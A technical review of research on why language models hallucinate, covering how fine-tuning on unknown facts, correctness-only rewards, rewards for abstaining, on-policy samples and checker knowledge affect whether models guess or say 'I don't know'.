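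The increase in hallucination from o1 to o3 did not become a general trend. Reasoning models now have the highest scores for knowledge and for right answers minus wrong ones, but some still guess on most of the questions they can't answer.

### Which explanations fit?

A reward for correctness alone is the explanation that best fits the change from o1 to o3. Such a reward ended Llama's abstentions in the TruthRL experiment and reduced refusals of flawed problems in Shi and colleagues' experiment. However, o1 was also trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, so this explanation requires the two models to have differed in the amount of training or in the reward. OpenAI's card does not identify such a difference.

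OpenAI's explanation, that o3 makes more claims, mostly restates the result, because making more claims on a short question means abstaining less. The explanation is more useful for long answers, where a model can add doubtful details without ever having to choose whether to abstain.

A model distilled from R1 imitates a demonstrator that knows more than it does, so it may learn to assert things it doesn't know. The losses in the tests by Yao and colleagues are consistent with this. The average score fell by 9.6 points for Llama-8B but only 2.0 points for Llama-70B, which presumably knows more of what R1 knows. But the tests measured only right answers, so they don't show whether the models gave more false ones, as this explanation predicts. Distillation also cannot explain the losses of models trained with reinforcement learning alone.

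Training on mathematics alone might explain those losses, because it doesn't reward a model for recalling a fact correctly or admitting that it doesn't know one. But the losses vary widely. DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA, while Qwen3-8B lost only 1.5 points on subjects outside mathematics in Wang and colleagues' RLVR run. Qwen3-8B could already reason before that training, so it had less to unlearn or relearn, which is consistent with the benefit Yao and colleagues attribute to an earlier SFT stage.

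Model size affects how much a model knows, but it does not determine whether the model guesses. OpenAI expected o4-mini to hallucinate more because it is small, and the model answered 24% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, also a small OpenAI reasoning model, answered almost as many correctly (22%) but only 26% incorrectly, and abstained on about half.

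## Does training on the model's own answers remove the knowledge mismatch?

The original argument against imitation was that a model learns to make things up when it is trained on answers from people who know more than it does. If so, training on the model's own answers should remove one cause of hallucination. How much this helps depends on how much hallucination those people's answers were causing and on the behavior the reward reinforces instead.

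### What fine-tuning on unknown facts does

To measure that harm, researchers first have to find out which facts a model already has. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. They put each question to the model with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four categories.

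| Category | Most probable answers | Random samples | Share of facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Any result | 24 |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Any result | 23 |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17 |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36 |

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. The model learned these facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the point of best performance on separate development questions, after 5–10 passes through the data, removing the Unknown facts left accuracy almost unchanged. After 50 passes, when the model had memorized every training answer, the Unknown facts lowered accuracy on new questions, and larger shares lowered it more.

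A simple formula describes the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the numbers of Known and Unknown training facts the model has learned so far, each divided by the size of the dataset. If half the dataset is Unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. In the run with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell, but by less, on question types that were not in the training data.

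Gekhman and colleagues then trained a separate model on each category. The table gives accuracy in percent at the early stop and after 50 passes.

| Training facts | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 0.6 → 0.7 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 1.0 → 1.3 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 0.4 → 2.2 |
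| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 0.6 → 3.2 |

After long training on Unknown facts, the model got only 56% of the HighlyKnown questions right, although the base model had answered them reliably. Gekhman and colleagues think it had learned to answer without drawing on its knowledge. Schulman and Goldberg's argument requires only a weaker effect, in which the model guesses when it lacks a fact but still gets the HighlyKnown questions right. Kaplan and colleagues proposed that new facts interfere with similar old ones, which could explain the loss equally well. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a later finding that fits interference, that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

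The last column shows that the model trained only on HighlyKnown facts got more than 99% of the Unknown questions wrong, even though it had no unknown facts to imitate. None of these datasets contained "I don't know" as an answer, so the model presumably answered anyway. Removing the knowledge mismatch from the demonstrations preserves what the model knows but does not teach it to abstain.

The experiment used one model and short questions. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta applied the same lesson when it fine-tuned Llama 3, by choosing examples that matched what the model had learned in pre-training.

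### What a model does with unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the habit of guessing more directly. They reasoned that a model can't learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, but can still lower its average loss with a "blind guess", a single distribution of responses that fits the unfamiliar examples as a group. They predicted that the model would give this guess to any unfamiliar new question.

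In one test, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions. The target answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new questions, the model favored the right answer when the material was familiar, but its predictions moved toward 50% B and 50% C as the material became less familiar. This shift is better evidence of a learned habit than the loss of HighlyKnown facts is, because interference between similar facts does not easily explain it.

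They also trained three models on trivia questions. They called a question unfamiliar if the base model got it wrong in more than 6 of 12 attempts.

| Training answers | Behavior as new questions become less familiar |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, true answers to the rest | More abstentions |
| "I don't know" to the same number of questions, chosen at random | Abstains about equally often throughout |

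The last two models were trained on the same number of abstentions, but only one learned to abstain when it lacked the answer. This supports the original argument about imitation, and also shows that imitation can teach appropriate abstention if the trainer knows which questions the model can't answer.

### The InstructGPT result

InstructGPT seemed to contradict the argument, because its supervised version hallucinated less than the version trained with reinforcement learning. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gave these percentages, combined across three model sizes.

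| Measure | GPT-3 (base model) | SFT | InstructGPT (SFT, then RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations on customers' requests (lower is better) | 41.4 | 7.8 | 17.2 |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4 | 20.6 | 41.3 |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the hallucination rate. However, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), this rate covers only closed-domain tasks such as summarization, where the answer should come from a text in the prompt. The person who writes an example summary and the language model trained to imitate it both work from the same article, so there is little knowledge mismatch. Goldberg had excluded such tasks from his argument and considered supervised training very effective for them.

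The TruthfulQA results, which depend on the model's own knowledge, show the opposite pattern. The next table shows the percentage of answers that were both truthful and informative under the standard prompt.

| Model size | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with some pre-training text mixed in (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 26.7 | 52.4 | 28.5 |
| 6 billion parameters | 25.3 | 57.4 | 46.4 |
| 175 billion parameters | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

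These figures come from an automatic grader that overstated the gains from reinforcement learning. TruthfulQA is also an imperfect test of knowledge mismatch, because its questions invite common misconceptions, which a model may repeat even when it has learned the correct fact.

The commenter who defended RLHF under Goldberg's post said that SFT had fewer hallucinations than RLHF only in the largest model, and by a small margin. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's averages. If each size counted equally and the two smaller models showed no difference, the largest would need a gap of about 28 points to produce the average gap of 9.4. So the increase in hallucinations under RLHF was probably not small, at least for the largest model. This increase suggests that a reward based on human preferences can make a model less faithful to a supplied text, but it provides little evidence about how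 such a reward affects answers that depend on facts the model doesn't know.

### The model's own samples

The proposed fix combined training on the model's own samples, negative feedback, and a reward that ranks abstaining above a wrong answer. Few experiments change only whether the model trains on its own samples. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, distinguishes whether the current model wrote the training answers from whether trainers keep collecting new data, two properties that often change together. Knowledge mismatch depends on who wrote the answers. Collecting new ones helps in a different way, by directing feedback at the model's current errors.

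The table compares the closest tests. The results are percentage-point differences in factual precision, which the teams measured in slightly different ways.

| Comparison | What varies | What else differs | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME's pilot study, SFT | Answers written from memory or with documents | Wording and detail | Memory, 2.2 |
| FLAME's pilot study, DPO | The same, for preferred answers | Wording, and how the pairs were ranked | Memory, 18.1 |
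| FLAME's SFT stage | The model's or people's answers to factual instructions | Style and length | Model's answers, 4.8 |
| Xilun Chen and colleagues, precision reward only | New samples (GRPO) or fixed ones (DPO) | Training algorithm | New samples, 1.9 |
| RLFH and FactTune | New samples or fixed ones | Algorithm, detail of the rewards, and a reward for informativeness | New samples, 1.1 |

The last row comes from Wen, Lu and colleagues' *On-Policy Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), an earlier version of the RLFH paper. They attribute the gain to both on-policy samples and finer rewards, but the comparison can't separate their effects. The RLFH model responded to only 65% of the HotpotQA prompts, compared with 95% for FactTune, though the scoring tool may have counted some hedged answers as refusals.

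In these comparisons, where the answers came from mattered more than how recent they were. The effect was largest when DPO rewarded details the model could not have known. The evidence that new samples help is weaker. Removing on-policy training from DCPO, the method with separate rewards for answers and confidence, lowered accuracy in mathematics by 4.5 points, but that result concerns reasoning more than recall.

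Training a model on answers it didn't write can also fail because the model is very unlikely to produce them. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that, on 2,000 general prompts, models gave higher probabilities to their own answers than to those from a standard preference dataset. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025), a study of models that describe images, argues that a model can never learn a preferred answer whose starting probability is near zero.

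That is strictly true only if the starting probability is zero. In the formula behind DPO, the best policy multiplies an answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) before rescaling, so an unlikely answer can become common. Suppose "I don't know" earns a reward 1 point higher than every other answer and β is 0.1. The best policy then gives that answer about 2% of the time if its starting probability is one in a million, and 96% of the time if it is one in a thousand.

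But a model trained on its own samples may never reach that policy, because it rarely produces an abstention to reward. Rarely stated confidence values fail to spread for the same reason. Answers from another source can help by showing the model responses it would almost never produce. Kang and colleagues used this approach, starting their reinforcement learning experiments from models that SFT had already taught to abstain on 40–50% of questions.

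The image study also points out that two samples from one model may share an error, in which case ranking them does little to correct it. It therefore has GPT-4V correct the model's answers with as few changes as possible, then uses SFT to make the corrected answers more probable before preference training. This is safer for images than for biographies because the model receives the picture that supports the correction. Correcting the birthplace in a biography would again train the model to state a fact it may not have learned.

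### Negative feedback

The effect of negative feedback is the hardest to isolate, because methods that remove it usually change the training answers too. Xilun Chen and colleagues first used SFT on the model's most precise responses, then applied DPO, which also lowers the probability of worse answers. Precision rose by another 12 points after DPO. This suggests that penalizing errors helps, but the DPO model also received more training.

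For short questions, negative feedback does not seem to be necessary. A trainer can find the questions the model usually gets wrong, change their target answers to "I don't know", and train the model to imitate those answers. Kang and colleagues' second trivia model learned to abstain this way, without any penalties.

Good target answers are much harder to write when the answers are long. Kang and colleagues point out that someone would have to write a biography that leaves out every detail the model is unsure of and keeps the rest. With a reward, the trainer only has to mark the false claims, and the model can learn to write without them. Negative feedback is therefore most useful where a good target answer is difficult to write.

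### Ranking abstention above a wrong answer

Kang and colleagues tested this last ingredient by training models with PPO on multiple-choice and trivia questions, using two rewards that differed only in the score for abstaining.

| Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | −3 | 0 | 3/5 |

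A random guess among four options earns −1.75 on average (0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3). That is better than abstaining under the first reward and worse under the second. As questions became less familiar, the models trained with the first reward guessed at random more often, and those trained with the second abstained more often.

Both kinds of model learned from their own samples, received heavy penalties for errors, and abstained often before reinforcement learning began. Training on a model's own samples and penalizing errors heavily therefore do not stop it from guessing, even if it often abstained beforehand. TruthRL reports the same contrast in other models, and its results for different abstention rewards show that the size of the reward also matters.

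A model trained on its own answers no longer has to imitate facts it doesn't know, but rewarding only correctness creates a new incentive to guess. This is consistent with the studies of reasoning training in which models refused less often after training.

### How far can imitation go without reinforcement learning?

Gekhman and colleagues also tested relabeling. They took the dataset that was half Unknown facts and replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know". Combining their response rates with their accuracy on attempted questions gives these results, in percent:

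| Training answers for Unknown facts | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, stopped early | 43.0 | 0.0 | 57.0 |
| True answers, 50 passes | 38.8 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| "I don't know", stopped early | 36.3 | 41.3 | 22.4 |
| "I don't know", 50 passes | 34.4 | 44.4 | 21.2 |

At the early stop, relabeling cut wrong answers by about 61%. TruthRL's three-outcome reward reduced Llama's wrong answers by the same proportion, though on different questions. But relabeling also lowered the share of right answers by almost seven points, while TruthRL lowered Llama's by about one. Relabeling also made long training less harmful, since accuracy on the questions the model attempted stayed at 61.8%.

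The model's earlier attempts determined which questions got an "I don't know", but the model did not write these training answers. The benefit came from matching the answers to what the model knew, so a trainer who tests the model first can get much of the gain on short questions with ordinary SFT.

Reinforcement learning may be less likely to spread refusals to other kinds of tasks. Wei and colleagues found this when they compared the two methods on grade-school math. Gekhman and colleagues did not test for this kind of over-refusal.

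For long answers, SFT on suitable targets has sometimes done as well as reinforcement learning or better. FLAME was more precise after its SFT stage than after DPO, and Luo and colleagues' SFT on labeled reasoning steps beat both rewards they compared it with. GPT-5 revised the final answers in Luo and colleagues' training data, but the revisions followed the labels on the model's own reasoning. In both cases, the training answers stayed close to what the model had written.

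### When the checker knows more or less than the model

A well-informed checker is less risky than a well-informed demonstrator because it doesn't give the model new text to copy. If a model writes two biographies and the checker checks them against the relevant Wikipedia article, the reward can only favor one of the two, so the model never has to produce a detail it wouldn't have written on its own.

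Training on the model's own samples excludes answers that it never produces, but the checker can still reward lucky guesses. Suppose a model guesses a birthplace eight times and is right once. If correct answers are rewarded, GRPO gives the correct guess an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38, so training encourages the model to assert a fact that it rarely got right. In Gekhman and colleagues' terms, the fact is WeaklyKnown at best.

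Their category experiment suggests how much difference this makes. After 50 passes, training on WeaklyKnown facts lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown questions to 73.5%, while training on Unknown facts lowered it to 55.8%, so the damage from WeaklyKnown facts was smaller but still large. The harm in reinforcement learning could be much less, because it does not usually repeat one answer so many times and penalties for failed guesses may offset some of the effect.

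A knowledge mismatch can also reappear in the reward model. Kang and colleagues built two reward models from Llama-2-7B to judge claims in biographies and plot summaries without looking anything up. They trained one on GPT-3.5's answers and the other on Llama-2-7B's own answers to the same prompts. FActScore labeled the claims in both sets, and the reward was +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one.

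GPT-3.5 often states facts that Llama hasn't learned, so a reward model trained on its answers can learn that unfamiliar claims tend to be true. Llama's own claims about unfamiliar subjects are mostly false, so a reward model trained on its answers learns to give such claims lower scores. As expected, the reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers greatly overestimated the quality of responses on unfamiliar subjects, and the one trained on Llama's answers did not.

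Overestimating the chance that a claim is true is harmful because it rewards the model for inventing details. A claim with a 30% chance of being true should receive an average reward of −1.5. If the reward model estimates the chance at 80%, the claim receives 1.0, and training encourages it. In the experiments, models trained with either reward model made about the same number of true claims, but the more cautious reward model led to far fewer false ones. For example, when asked about *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model described a small yellow dog and his owner, while the model trained with the cautious reward described it only as a series of short films featuring puppets.

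Some of the benefit may come from a match in writing style. The cautious reward model was trained on the same kind of text it later scored, while the other was trained on text in GPT-3.5's style, so its errors could have come from unfamiliar writing as well as unfamiliar facts. Newer methods, such as Binary RAR and Xilun Chen and colleagues' reward, avoid much of this problem by checking answers against retrieved documents during training.

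A checker that can consult documents needs reading skill more than stored knowledge. Wen and colleagues tried several checkers when they trained Vicuna-7B, an older open model, with RLFH. The table shows true and false claims per answer on HotpotQA questions.

| Checker | True claims | False claims | Questions answered (%) | FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.4 | 6.3 | 91.0 | 56.9 |
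| Vicuna-7B | 4.2 | 2.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | 9.4 | 4.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 9.3 | 4.7 | 78.1 | 67.2 |
| Mixtral | 13.1 | 8.3 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 75.0 | 63.8 |

Vicuna-7B got the highest FActScore when it checked its own answers, but largely because it said less, making 43% fewer true claims than before training. Training with the two mid-sized checkers increased true claims and reduced false ones. Using GPT-4, the strongest model in the table, as the checker led to the lowest FActScore of the trained versions, possibly because Wen and colleagues had it check all the claims at once to save money. Self-checking did not shorten Llama's biographies in the later version of the experiment.
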